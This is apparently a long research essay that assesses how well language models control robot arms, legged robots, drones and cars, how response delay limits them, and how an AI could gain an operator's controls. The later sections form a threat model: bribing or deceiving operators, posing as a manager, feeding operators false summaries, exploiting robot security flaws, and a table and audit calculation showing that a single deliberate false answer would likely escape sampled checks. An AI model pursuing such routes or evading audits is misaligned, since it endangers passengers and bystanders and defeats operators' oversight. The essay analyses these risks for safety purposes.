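Both the 95% and the 11.1% are Astra's results, so a model's score depends heavily on the choice of task. Zhou and colleagues designed the LIBERO-GeoMotion tasks to be easy to understand but hard to carry out. The hand must line up exactly, or move and turn at the same time, and the model has to predict how each contact will affect the object. On the real arm, Astra reliably picked things up and put them down, but it failed some of the constrained tasks every time, and some of its grips were unsafe.

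RoboDojo shows the same split within a single benchmark. Astra briefly led its public ranking, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did so by excelling at tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, though it struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. With a couple more precision tasks among the 42, one of them might have ranked first, so headlines saying that a general model beat the robot models deserve some suspicion. But most household work needs both kinds of skill, and it is not obvious what mix of tasks would be fair.

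The software between the model and the arm also matters a good deal. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts with these tools, in a median of 4 minutes, and the average AI processing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts is a small sample, but luck can hardly explain such large drops in both time and cost. Testing a model with clumsy controls can therefore badly underestimate what it would do with good ones.

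### Walking through rooms

For a legged robot with a pretrained walking policy, the equivalent command is a speed and a turning rate. Berman and colleagues tested the models on eleven navigation tasks with a simulated Go2, including mazes, a search for a red ball, and a return to the start after all the markers had vanished. On a scale of 0 to 100, Mythos Preview scored 54 at its best setting and Opus 4.6 scored about 40. Every model improved when it received the robot's compass heading as text, and, as with the arm, a plain number helped more than an enriched picture.

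The models were weak at planning a route in advance. In one task, they had a map of an L-shaped corridor but no camera, and had to write out all the movements before the robot took a step. Mythos Preview did this well after one practice run. Neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever finished a longer course, even after twenty practice runs. The researchers concluded that the models had learned one particular sequence of moves and were not yet general planners.

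Berman and colleagues did only a few runs with a real Go2 and present them as anecdotes. The robot had to turn round and walk to an overturned table about 25 feet (8 metres) away, marked with a large blue X. Some models stopped short. Older ones missed the table and kept reporting that they were getting closer while the robot walked away from it. Grok 4.1 Fast spotted the X reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass until somebody stopped it. In another run, Opus 4.6 had a green crosshair drawn on its camera picture. It reasoned that a rubbish bin to the left of the crosshair was out of the way and walked the robot straight into it. The robot dragged the bin with one leg for a couple of metres.

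No model completed a loop of the office corridors, whatever aids the researchers added. Some went past the opening they should have taken, while others turned too early, lost track of where the robot was, and headed back. A delivery worker would learn this route in one morning. Getting lost may be a more serious weakness than poor balance for an AI that borrows a legged robot to look around, because pretrained policies are easy to find for walking but not for navigation.

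Newer models may have solved the easier version of this problem. On 25 November 2026, the research company Artificial Analysis published a test of nine models with a simulated G1. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine earned full marks for steering through a warehouse without moving the packages. However, they first had five practice runs on each task, though in a different layout, and a simulated warehouse has glass doors to misread only if someone adds them.

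### Choosing goals and skills

At the next level, the model names a destination or an action, and the robot works out the movements. Jacobs's *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* describes a 2025 test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, in which models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner. The models could send it to a set of coordinates, and the overall job was to find butter in an office and deliver it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people using the same commands completed 95%.

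This test separates the models' failings from the robot's unusually well, because the people's score shows that the robot could do the job. The 55-point gap between people and the models must therefore come from the models' judgement and their sense of space. By contrast, when a human operator struggled with 1X's NEO, the robot or the link must have been partly at fault. However, the models tested are more than a year old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is far behind the ones that companies now sell.

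*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a more capable body, a real Unitree G1 robot, in a kitchen the robot had not seen before. The robot first explored the room, recording video, depth images and lidar scans while Astra chose where to look. Astra then built a three-dimensional model of the room from the recordings. To do its jobs, Astra could call on a small library of skills: walk to a place on the map, pick something up, put it down, open a drawer, or take something out of a drawer. Other software carried out each skill, retried when a grip failed, and reported the outcome to Astra.

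In one of two filmed jobs, a person asks the robot for forgotten medicine that is out of sight in a drawer. Astra finds the right drawer from its stored pictures. The robot hooks the handle, walks backwards to open the drawer, takes the medicine and hands it over. It also throws away a bad carton, as the person asked. Nobody had trained the system for that kitchen. The map and stored pictures gave it the kind of memory that the models lacked in Anthropic's corridors.

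These are demonstrations, however, and a film of one success does not show any failures before it. One clip of the robot reaching into a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed. Epoch AI warns that robots may be unreliable in use at tasks that look solved in a demonstration.

Artificial Analysis's November test provides some of the missing numbers, for the same type of robot in simulation. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten household and industrial jobs. With partial credit, it scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the original GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra could play a toy piano perfectly, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all nine models together placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In every successful attempt to shelve a box, the robot pressed it between its palms without using its fingers. In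 a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

The contrast with HomeBody probably arises partly because Huh and colleagues supplied the grasp as a finished skill, whereas in the simulation the model had to write the code that closed the hand. If so, a shared library of reliable skills would help an AI operator more than a somewhat cleverer model would, at least for the next few months.

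Waddle Labs is trying to sell something in between. According to Extruct AI, the company connects language models to robot arms through a single programming interface. The models split a request into steps, write code for each one, hand some of the movements to a VLA and check the outcome. They supposedly arrive at a working policy in about 20 minutes. Isola includes Waddle's launch among recent demonstrations he considers tantalising evidence that "something is starting to change". But the 20-minute figure doesn't measure how often the resulting policy works.

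CaP-Agent0, a research system, writes its own code for robots, starting from low-level building blocks. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that it matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, it did about as well as π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model from the company Physical Intelligence.

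### Approving what a pretrained policy proposes

An operator has the least to do when it only approves or corrects proposed movements. Anthropic tested this arrangement by pairing each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed every movement of the arm. All the models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm on their own, but worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor, which succeeded 86% of the time on the standard tasks, according to Understanding Robots.

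That sounds odd, since a supervisor could always match the policy by agreeing to everything. The trouble is that every correction can also be a mistake. Let $p$ be the VLA's success rate when it works alone, $f$ the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils, and $c$ the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. The success rate of the pair is then roughly

$$s = p(1-f) + (1-p)c$$

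and supervision helps only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.86$, the right-hand side is about 6. A supervisor that spoils one success in ten has to rescue more than 61% of the failures just to break even, and those are the hard cases. (This treats each attempt as a whole, whereas the real models intervened at single movements, so it gives the shape of the problem and not a prediction.)

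Mythos Preview was the best model at moving the arm on its own, but when it supervised a VLA on the standard tasks, it did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode the VLA when leaving it alone would have worked.

MolmoAct, the VLA, had never learned the three new kitchen tasks and failed all of them on its own ($p = 0$), so the general models had no successes to spoil and any rescue was a gain. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 each succeeded on some attempts, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. With 36 attempts per model, the exact rates are uncertain.

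A good supervisor can tell the familiar tasks, where the VLA is good, from the new ones, where it is useless. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted the VLA's proposals about as often on both. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 deferred to it often on the familiar tasks and much less on the new ones. They had noticed that the VLA was failing, even if they often couldn't fix the problem. Remote assistants for self-driving cars need the same ability, because their job is to know when the car's own plan is wrong.

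Berman and colleagues draw the safety lesson that testing a model on its own will understate what it can do when somebody connects it to a competent controller. That seems right, but it depends on how well the controller suits the job. In September 2026 Robocurve tested MolmoAct2, a newer version of the VLA, and two general-purpose models on the same five dangerous tasks with real arms, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that, of the attempts each model actually made, Astra completed 60 of 97, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71. An AI that took over an arm running MolmoAct2 would therefore have done better without using it. MolmoAct2 had also failed all 100 attempts in an earlier Robocurve test with stationery.

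*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports a similar ordering in simulation, with Astra well ahead of VLAs not adapted to the tasks. It also reports that general-purpose models can recover from their own failed movements and identify the right objects in varied scenes. But a VLA trained on the specific task can perform well, as MolmoAct's 86% shows.

Roboticists disagree about whether VLAs will remain in use. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it. He considers Astra too slow to react to sudden changes, and it is also far too large to run on the robot, so a small local model would still have to take over when the internet connection fails. Shen's arrangement may be more convenient for an AI that needs an existing body, because the robot would already have the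 local model.

### Drones, cars and heavy equipment

Software can also keep a drone balanced while the model decides where to go. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, in which Andon Labs tested 15 models on finding and following a person through an office with a small drone. Andon split the job into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person, and keeping them in view. The baseline was software that Andon's staff wrote with help from AI coding tools.

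Claude Fable 5 reached that standard on four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on only three on average. It failed at building the map. When Andon let it fly the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference software did. But errors in its map carried over into the navigation, and it flew the drone into a wall it mistook for a doorway, so it could not get from one room to the next. Anthropic calls the map the missing piece and expects the whole job to come within reach once a model can build one. That is plausible, although the drone flew slowly in one office with few people around.

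Small open models have different weaknesses. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that they navigated well, but often broke the required command format or failed to stop when they had finished. Better vision would not fix either problem, and failing to stop makes a model a poor choice for controlling any machine heavy enough to cause harm.

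There is much less evidence for cars. Understanding Robots mentions a video of Astra driving a car in a parking lot, one of many demonstrations that followed the model's release. The video shows a single drive and gives no success rate, and a car in a parking lot can wait for its next command without blocking traffic.

None of these tests had a language model control a mining truck, a quay crane or an excavator. Of these machines, the excavator is most like the robot arms tested, and the arm results are discouraging for it because digging is nearly all contact.

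## How much does delay limit an AI at the controls?

In the joint-control tests, Berman and colleagues stopped the simulator's clock while a model chose its next command. A real robot keeps falling and a real car keeps rolling while the operator decides. The network takes time to carry the picture and the command, and the model takes time to choose. If something appears in front of the machine, the machine can respond only after

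$$t = t_{\text{picture}} + t_{\text{choice}} + t_{\text{command}}$$

All three terms are fractions of a second when a human operator makes a simple response, but with a language model the middle term is usually several seconds, far longer than the other two combined.

### Delay on the network

Senator Markey asked the self-driving companies how long it takes from a car's request until a person starts dealing with it, and from the person's answer until the car acts. Most of the figures he got back answer a narrower question, which is how long a signal spends in transit in one direction. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected them:

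| Company | One-way delay | Round trip, if both directions are alike |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 200–280 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | 380 ms (as reported) |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | 500 ms |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 666 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure | |

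Waymo argues in McNamara's letter that distance matters less than the route through the network, because its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's staff reply, correctly, that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer. The difference is only a tenth of a second each way, though, and McNamara puts the average time from a car's request to the answer at "a matter of seconds". Most of that must be the person looking and typing. An AI doing the same job could run in almost any well-connected data centre without the distance making much difference.

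Senator Edward J. Markey plans a bill that would set standards for the delay between vehicle and operator, according to his office. If those standards covered only network delay, an AI model that took ten seconds to produce each answer could still meet them.

### The study behind the 300-millisecond warning

Markey's report also warns that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. In the study, which Neumeier (2023) describes in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, 28 licensed drivers used a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors to steer round cones, follow a winding road and park between other cars. The researchers delayed the picture and the driver's commands by 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds each, and the equipment added another 67 milliseconds.

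On the cone course, drivers typically averaged 20 km/h with no added delay, 18 km/h with the shorter delay and 15 km/h with the longer one. They also left the lane significantly more often with the longer delay. Even the longer delay had no significant effect on parking, which drivers did at about 4 km/h.

The delay applied in both directions, so the longer setting was a 600-millisecond round trip. Neumeier concludes that a round trip below 300 milliseconds is good enough for trained operators. Doubling the companies' one-way figures for comparison puts Waymo's American centres right at that limit and Motional, Nuro and Waymo's overseas centres over it. However, none of these companies steers cars over those links, and Markey's staff acknowledge that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Tesla's staff do sometimes steer, but Tesla did not report its delay.

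A newer experiment, *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), found milder effects. In it, 25 people took over a simulated self-driving car in situations such as a faulty railway crossing, with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay and varying video quality. With 300 milliseconds added, drivers made more steering corrections, but with the better of the two degraded video settings they drove about as fast as under the best conditions. The crash rate with 300 milliseconds added was 2.3 times the rate with 100, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6.

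The best conditions were already poor. The simulator had a delay of 413 milliseconds before the researchers added any, which is well over Neumeier's limit. The study therefore compares a long delay with a longer one and is weak evidence that 700 milliseconds is tolerable. (It also reports that drivers' hearts beat faster under delay, but its table has the heart rate and the interval between beats both going up, which can't be right.)

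Real mobile networks also fluctuate. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite 4G tests in American cities where the delay averaged 82 milliseconds, and other American measurements as high as 358 milliseconds. Neumeier measured networks from moving cars in Germany and found that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the networks varied too much to rely on all the time.

### The time a model takes to choose

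Setting a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, according to Berman and colleagues. Models without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. That is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow.

Roboticists model a standing humanoid as an upside-down pendulum, which shows why the command rate has to be so high. If the centre of mass is 0.8 metres up and the robot receives 83 commands a second, a lean grows by about 4% between commands, which is easy to correct. In 2.5 seconds it grows more than 6,000-fold, enough to turn a one-millimetre lean into a fall.

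Even the slower rate is probably optimistic for an operator that depends on cameras. In Anthropic's logs, text-only replies without reasoning usually took 2 to 8 seconds, and replies to one or two pictures took 5 to 15. With high reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds and sometimes as long as three minutes. These are rough, informal readings from shared servers.

Reducing a model's reasoning saves time, and some models navigate almost as well with less. Opus 4.6's navigation score varied by no more than 2.6 points out of 100 whether it used no reasoning, a fixed budget or the maximum. But Mythos Preview, the best navigator in the study, scored nearly 14 points higher at its maximum setting than at a low one.

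Berman and colleagues expect models to become faster, but response time would have to halve eight or nine times to close a 200- to 400-fold gap. Public timings of newer models controlling robots are scarce, so it is hard to say how far the gap has narrowed since July 2026. In one of the few examples, Robocurve's bottle test, better controls cut GPT-6 Astra's time by about three-quarters without a change of model. Even so, a car could not wait four seconds for its next steering command.

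### Metres travelled between commands

A vehicle moving at speed $v$ travels a distance $d = vt$ during a delay $t$. At 10 mph, the top speed for Tesla's remote drivers, that is about 4.5 metres for each second of delay. At 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, it is about 0.9 metres.

| Operator | Time per command | Distance at 2 mph | Distance at 10 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
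| Person reacting over a 300 ms round trip | About 0.6 s | 0.5 m | 2.7 m |
| Model at 0.2–0.4 commands a second | 2.5–5 s | 2–4.5 m | 11–22 m |
| Model given one or two pictures | 5–15 s | 4.5–13 m | 22–67 m |
| Model with high reasoning | 15–60 s | 13–54 m | 67–270 m |

The obvious remedy is to slow down. Neumeier developed an algorithm that recommends a lower speed as network delay rises, taking account of braking distance, curves and the vehicle ahead. The same reasoning works for a slow model. A vehicle that brakes at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

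$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. With firm braking ($a$ = 5 metres per second squared), the human remote driver in the table needs about 4.7 metres to stop from 10 mph. A model that takes 5 seconds per command would have to drive at about 2 mph to stop in the same distance, and one that takes 2.5 seconds could go at nearly 4 mph. Those are the favourable cases. If a child steps out just after the camera has taken a picture, the model will not get a picture of the child until its next turn, which can double the delay.

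Steering is harder still. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) assumes a steering command every 10 milliseconds. A person can supply 100 commands a second without deciding on each one, because the equipment keeps sending the wheel's position as they turn it. A model that outputs one steering angle every few seconds leaves the wheel fixed in between.

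Several copies of a model could take turns to supply commands more often. Ten copies, each taking 5 seconds and starting half a second apart, would deliver a command every half second. The car would steer more smoothly, but each command would still be based on a picture 5 seconds old, and the scene would have changed since then.

Tesla's safeguards may not detect an AI that takes too long to choose its commands. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, the company's system checks connection quality, among other things, before accepting an operator's commands. An AI with an excellent connection would presumably pass that check, however slowly it chose each command.

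### A slow planner over a fast controller

Delay limits an AI less if the machine has software that can act during the wait. A small drone's flight controller, for example, sends commands directly to the motors and keeps the aircraft level without input from the pilot (*Robot builds a robot's brain*, 2025). The pilot only has to choose where it goes.

A walking policy does the same for a robot dog. Suppose a model has to steer the robot to a table 8 metres away, and each command makes the robot walk for two seconds at half a metre a second and then stand still. The model needs eight commands. At 5 to 15 seconds per command, it spends 40 to 120 seconds choosing them, and the robot spends 16 seconds walking. That is slow, but the robot stays upright, and the model needs to send only one command every few seconds instead of 83 every second.

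How much this helps depends on what the fast software can detect. A basic walking policy keeps the robot upright but will walk it into a glass door if the model steers it there. A self-driving car's software also detects obstacles, so it can brake before the operator reacts. Zoox told Markey that its remote staff do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision, and Motional said its system does not depend on continuous driving inputs from a person.

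For a robot arm, a VLA can be the fast model that carries out a slower planner's instructions. It saves time only if the planner lets it make several movements without checking each one. In Anthropic's supervised tests, the language model reviewed the VLA's proposals one at a time, and running the VLA also took computing time. A set of 200 attempts took 8 to 18 hours, compared with 6 to 12 when the language model moved the arm by itself. That arrangement was useful for measuring the models' judgement, but a faster one would have the planner give an instruction, let the VLA work for a few seconds and then look at the result.

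A model can also do its slow thinking beforehand by writing the fast controller itself. In Anthropic's Project Pilot, the model's software flew the drone without waiting for the model, but only at low speed. Preparing everything in advance also carries a risk. When Fable 5's map was wrong, the drone hit a wall before the model could reconsider.

### Which machines can wait for a slow operator?

A stationary arm can wait almost indefinitely if the objects it handles also stay still. A cup on a counter will be in the same place 15 seconds later, but a parcel on a conveyor belt will have moved. A hovering drone with room around it can also wait, as can a wheeled robot that stops after each movement. In these cases, delay mostly makes the work slow and expensive.

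Delay matters least for machines that drive themselves and only occasionally need a decision from an operator. Waymo's remote assistants take seconds to answer, so a model that replied in 5 to 15 seconds would be somewhat slow for the job but not hopeless. Rio Tinto's trucks and the automated cranes in container yards also keep working between instructions. However, May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, so an answer could come too late to have any effect. The company has not published the cut-off.

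Heavy machines under direct control vary in how well they tolerate delay. An excavator normally stops moving when the operator releases the levers, so a model could dig in short movements with long pauses, though the work would be poor and very expensive. An underwater vehicle can hold its depth and heading while its pilot thinks, but a current may still push it sideways into the structure it is inspecting.

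A quay crane would give a slow model much more trouble, because the container goes on swinging after the crane stops. A load on a cable of length $L$ swings out and back in

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

which is about nine seconds for 20 metres of cable. A correction that arrives four and a half seconds late catches the load moving in the opposite direction and makes the swing worse. The model would need software on the crane that damps the swing automatically.

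Today's models are far too slow to control a legged robot's joints directly, but a walking policy can do that for them. Vay's remotely driven cars have no equivalent, because the remote driver does the steering and braking. At 30 mph, such a car would travel 34 to 67 metres between a model's commands. It would have to slow to 2 to 4 mph for the model to stop it in time, and at that speed it would be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

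## How could an AI come to hold an operator's controls?

In the robot tests described so far, people arranged the model's access. Anthropic's researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, and Andon Labs gave its models the commands for the vacuum cleaner. Outside a laboratory, a company could give an AI system an operator's job, or an owner could connect one to a machine. An AI without such permission would have to persuade somebody with access to help it, or hack into the controls.

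### Companies that give AI part of the job

If an AI works for the operating company, the company gives it an account and builds the connection, so the AI doesn't need a stolen password. The company has to believe that the AI is good enough, and the machine has to accept answers in a form the AI can produce. Self-driving cars that use remote assistance already nearly meet the second requirement, because the car sends pictures and a question and waits for a reply.

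Waymo has at least considered having a model answer questions from its cars. In December 2023 it applied for a patent on a system in which a car that meets an unexpected problem composes a question about it and sends it to a remote computer, along with some sensor data. A model that accepts both images and text answers the question, and the car uses the answer to decide how to drive. In one version the question is multiple choice. Waymo's human assistants have much the same exchange with its cars today.

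The patent examiner rejected the application in the first round, and it was still pending in May 2026, according to Prosecution Insights' *Methods and Systems for using a Visual Language Model*, a copy of the patent office's records. The examiner objected that a person could do all of this mentally, which is true of much remote assistance, and that two older patents made the idea obvious. But the patent cited for the visual language model, or VLM, uses "VLM" to mean a "vehicle lifecycle manager" that controls the car's power, so the obviousness objection seems to rest on a mix-up. The application doesn't show that Waymo uses the system, and the company's letter to Senator Markey describes only human assistants.

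Motional describes a more gradual change in an undated post. When one of its cars is stuck, an operator can draw a line on a screen for the car to follow. If that works, the company has a proven solution and the car's sensor data from that moment. A neural network trained on such examples can propose a path the next time a car gets stuck, and the operator reviews and approves it. Motional also wanted software to rank the cars' requests by urgency, taking into account whether the car had a passenger and how long it had been waiting. Much of this was still a plan when Motional wrote the post, and the network would be specialised. Still, if operators came to approve nearly every proposal, the software would in practice be choosing the paths.

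Researchers at Purdue University and Toyota have tried a general-purpose model in a supporting role. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each car sends a short message listing nearby lane lines, the objects it has detected and the path it plans to take. A model in a data centre summarises the scene for the operator, comments on the car's plan and scores how urgently the car needs a person. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger. Any guidance from the operator goes through the company's existing system, so the model never sends the car a command.

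The messages are 625 times smaller than the camera images they replace, and they take up less of the model's memory than the same information sent as ordinary text. Judging by Peng and colleagues' memory figures, a 40-gigabyte processor could handle about 18 cars at once, compared with one using text. That could make it affordable to watch every car in a large fleet all the time. The researchers tested the system on recorded drives, some with deliberately poor plans substituted, so its performance with a working fleet is unknown. If a company relied on the scores, a car that needed help but received a 0 might get no human attention.

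Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker, already uses a general-purpose model commercially for part of the work of inspection. Its four-legged robot Spot takes pictures at industrial sites, and Google's Gemini models analyse them, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Boston Dynamics integrates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model into Spot inspection platform* (2026). Boston Dynamics switched the customers enrolled in its learning programme to the Gemini version on 8 April 2026. Interpreting the pictures doesn't require the model to control the robot's legs.

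Some companies may drop the remote operator instead of replacing them. Coco Robotics makes delivery robots that have relied on remote human drivers. Its new robot, Coco 2, drives itself at up to 13 mph in streets and bike lanes, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). A general-purpose model would have less to take over at a company like this, because software built for the robot now drives it.

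None of these examples has a general-purpose model doing a remote operator's job alone. If a company did that, its own staff would know, but passengers and politicians might not. In his 14 questions to the self-driving companies, Markey never asked whether the remote assistant was a person, and he assumed it was in the question about delay. At least six of the seven companies require their assistants to hold a driving licence. A model can't hold one, but a company can change its own hiring rules. California's motor vehicle department might notice, as Nuro told Markey that the department reviews the company's California-based assistants and adds them to its permits.

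### Owners who connect an AI themselves

An owner has an even simpler route if the machine accepts commands from the owner's own software, as Spot and the programmable versions of Unitree's robots do. Developers normally write out the logic of each task using Spot's existing commands. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* encourages them to try giving a model such as Gemini Robotics an instruction in ordinary language instead, and letting the model choose when to use the robot.

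Someone still has to unpack the robot, charge it and pick it up when it falls. An AI acting on its own behalf could perhaps pay for a robot, but it would need a person to take delivery and do this work.

Isola points out that putting AI into a robot has so far been a deliberate engineering choice that takes substantial effort. If a software update were enough, fewer people would have to take part in the decision, so fewer could question it.

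The manufacturer might not notice either. Unitree says its robots work offline by default, and that a connected robot sends back only basic data such as serial number and health status, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. If so, Unitree would have no obvious way to tell whether a person or a language model was controlling the robot. 1X is better placed to notice, because its staff and software take part in NEO's remote sessions. It could also end the subscription of a customer who rents the robot.

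Buying is an expensive way for an AI to get many robots. Tau spends $50,000 on each of its cleaning robots. At that price, a thousand would cost $50 million, and an order that large would probably attract attention. An AI that relies on one willing owner would get only one robot or a few.

Owners sometimes want to control machines in ways that aren't officially supported. Early in 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal decided to steer his new DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller, and he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine communicated. He accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). The AI helped build the connection, but a person did the steering.

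### People who could be persuaded or paid

An AI without permission to use the controls might offer money to a remote operator, pose as a manager, or persuade a robot's owner to open a remote-control session. The person it approached would need useful access, a reason to agree, and a chance to act before a colleague stepped in. There is little direct evidence that an AI has done this with a robot or a vehicle, though the companies involved would have little reason to publicise a case.

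The checks that self-driving companies described to Markey mostly address dangers other than an operator being bribed or tricked. May Mobility looks at applicants' criminal and driving records, and Tesla adds a drug test. These checks may exclude bad drivers and some dishonest people, but they don't show who would accept a bribe or believe a convincing message from a fake supervisor.

Some rules against distraction would probably help more. During shifts, May Mobility keeps its assistants' phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing on their computers. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor. An AI therefore couldn't easily watch the work through an accomplice's phone and dictate the answers. It could give instructions beforehand, but Waymo's assistants and Tesla's operators don't choose which car they get, so the accomplice would have to wait for a suitable request.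 The company could also identify the accomplice afterwards. Interiano says Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the assistance software, and links the recording to that person's user ID.

A household robot has fewer people around it. NEO's owner must approve each remote session, which keeps out uninvited operators, but an owner who believes a false story could still approve one.

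An AI that already advises operators could mislead them into misdirecting a car, without having to recruit anybody. An operator using FleetAgent would read its summary to catch up on a car they hadn't been watching. If the summary were false, an honest operator might send bad guidance from a valid account, and the company's log would name the operator as the sender.

### What the operator's login protects against

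May Mobility described its protections to Markey. Before a computer and a vehicle exchange anything, each has to prove its identity with a digital certificate. The system encrypts what they send and blocks expired or unauthorised commands. Assistants need more than one proof of identity to sign in, and the company logs their attempts. A security centre monitors data traffic between the vehicles and the company's computers. The vehicle's log records every proposal an assistant makes, and the company records assistants' screens throughout their shifts.

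Tesla and Waymo require hardware as one proof of identity, so a stolen password isn't enough. Waymo's assistants can use only the tools they have passed a test for, and they can't access the system that enforces this limit. Zoox wrote in its letter that its vehicles communicate over a private wireless network that only authorised Zoox devices can join.

These measures do much less against an AI agent that the company has authorised:

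| Measure | Against an outsider | Against an authorised agent that misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates and encryption | Block unknown computers and stop anyone altering messages | Nothing, because its messages are genuine |
| Login with several proofs of identity | Makes a stolen password useless by itself | Nothing once the company has signed it in |
| Blocking expired commands | Stops someone reusing an old command | Stops only answers that come too late |
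| Separate permissions for each account | Limit what a stolen account can do | Keep it to the tools it has been given |
| Software that assigns the vehicles | Stops an intruder with an operator's account picking a target | Stops it picking a target |
| Logs and recordings | Help to trace a break-in | Let the company discover what it did, usually afterwards |

The first three measures confirm that a command is current and comes from an approved sender. An authorised agent passes these checks even when its commands are harmful. Protection against a misbehaving AI would therefore depend mainly on the narrow permissions and the records.

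A model that communicates through a software connection has no screen to record, so the company would instead have to save the pictures and text the model received and everything it wrote back. That could be a better record than a video of a person at a desk, but a person or another program would have to examine it.

Companies usually examine a sample. Tesla, for instance, told Markey that it audits selected sessions every week. If a company checks a random share $q$ of all sessions, and an agent misbehaves in $n$ of them, the chance of checking at least one bad session is

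$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose the company checks a random 1% of sessions (a made-up figure, since the companies don't publish theirs). An agent that misbehaves in 100 sessions then has a 63% chance of having at least one of them checked, compared with 1% for an agent that misbehaves in only one. Random checks will therefore probably catch a model that keeps misreading school buses but miss one that gives thousands of good answers and a single deliberately false one. A crash would lead to a review of that session, but only after the car had acted on the false answer.

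### Security flaws that exposed robots

An intruder needs a flaw or a stolen login, and a machine that is switched on and within reach. Security researchers and hobbyists have found such flaws in several robots on sale, and the largest case is Azdoufal's.

A DJI Romo owner who tried to steer his own robot vacuum gained access to thousands of others. The flaw allowed remote control of about 7,000 machines around the world and live access to their cameras and microphones, according to *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's list of AI incidents. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* quotes a social media post, dated 11 February 2026, that puts the number above 10,000. The post also says that the fault was on DJI's servers and that the company had finally fixed it. TechRadar's *A simple hack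 gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that the fix was incomplete and that DJI was still working on the flaws. DJI may have fixed the main flaw and left smaller ones.

Seven thousand machines probably outnumber all the humanoid robots doing useful work, if Zhou's estimate of the low thousands is right. A fault on a company's server can expose every machine that connects to it, so an intruder doesn't have to attack them one by one. The Romo is a poor body, however, because it is about as big as a large terrier and can only drive around a floor, watch and listen.

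Unitree's robots are fewer but more capable, and researchers have reported flaws in them three times in about a year and a half. The first was a backdoor, a hidden way in, which Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) covered in April. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, called it intentional. Unitree said that newer models, including the Go2 robot dog and its humanoids, had a more secure version and were not affected.

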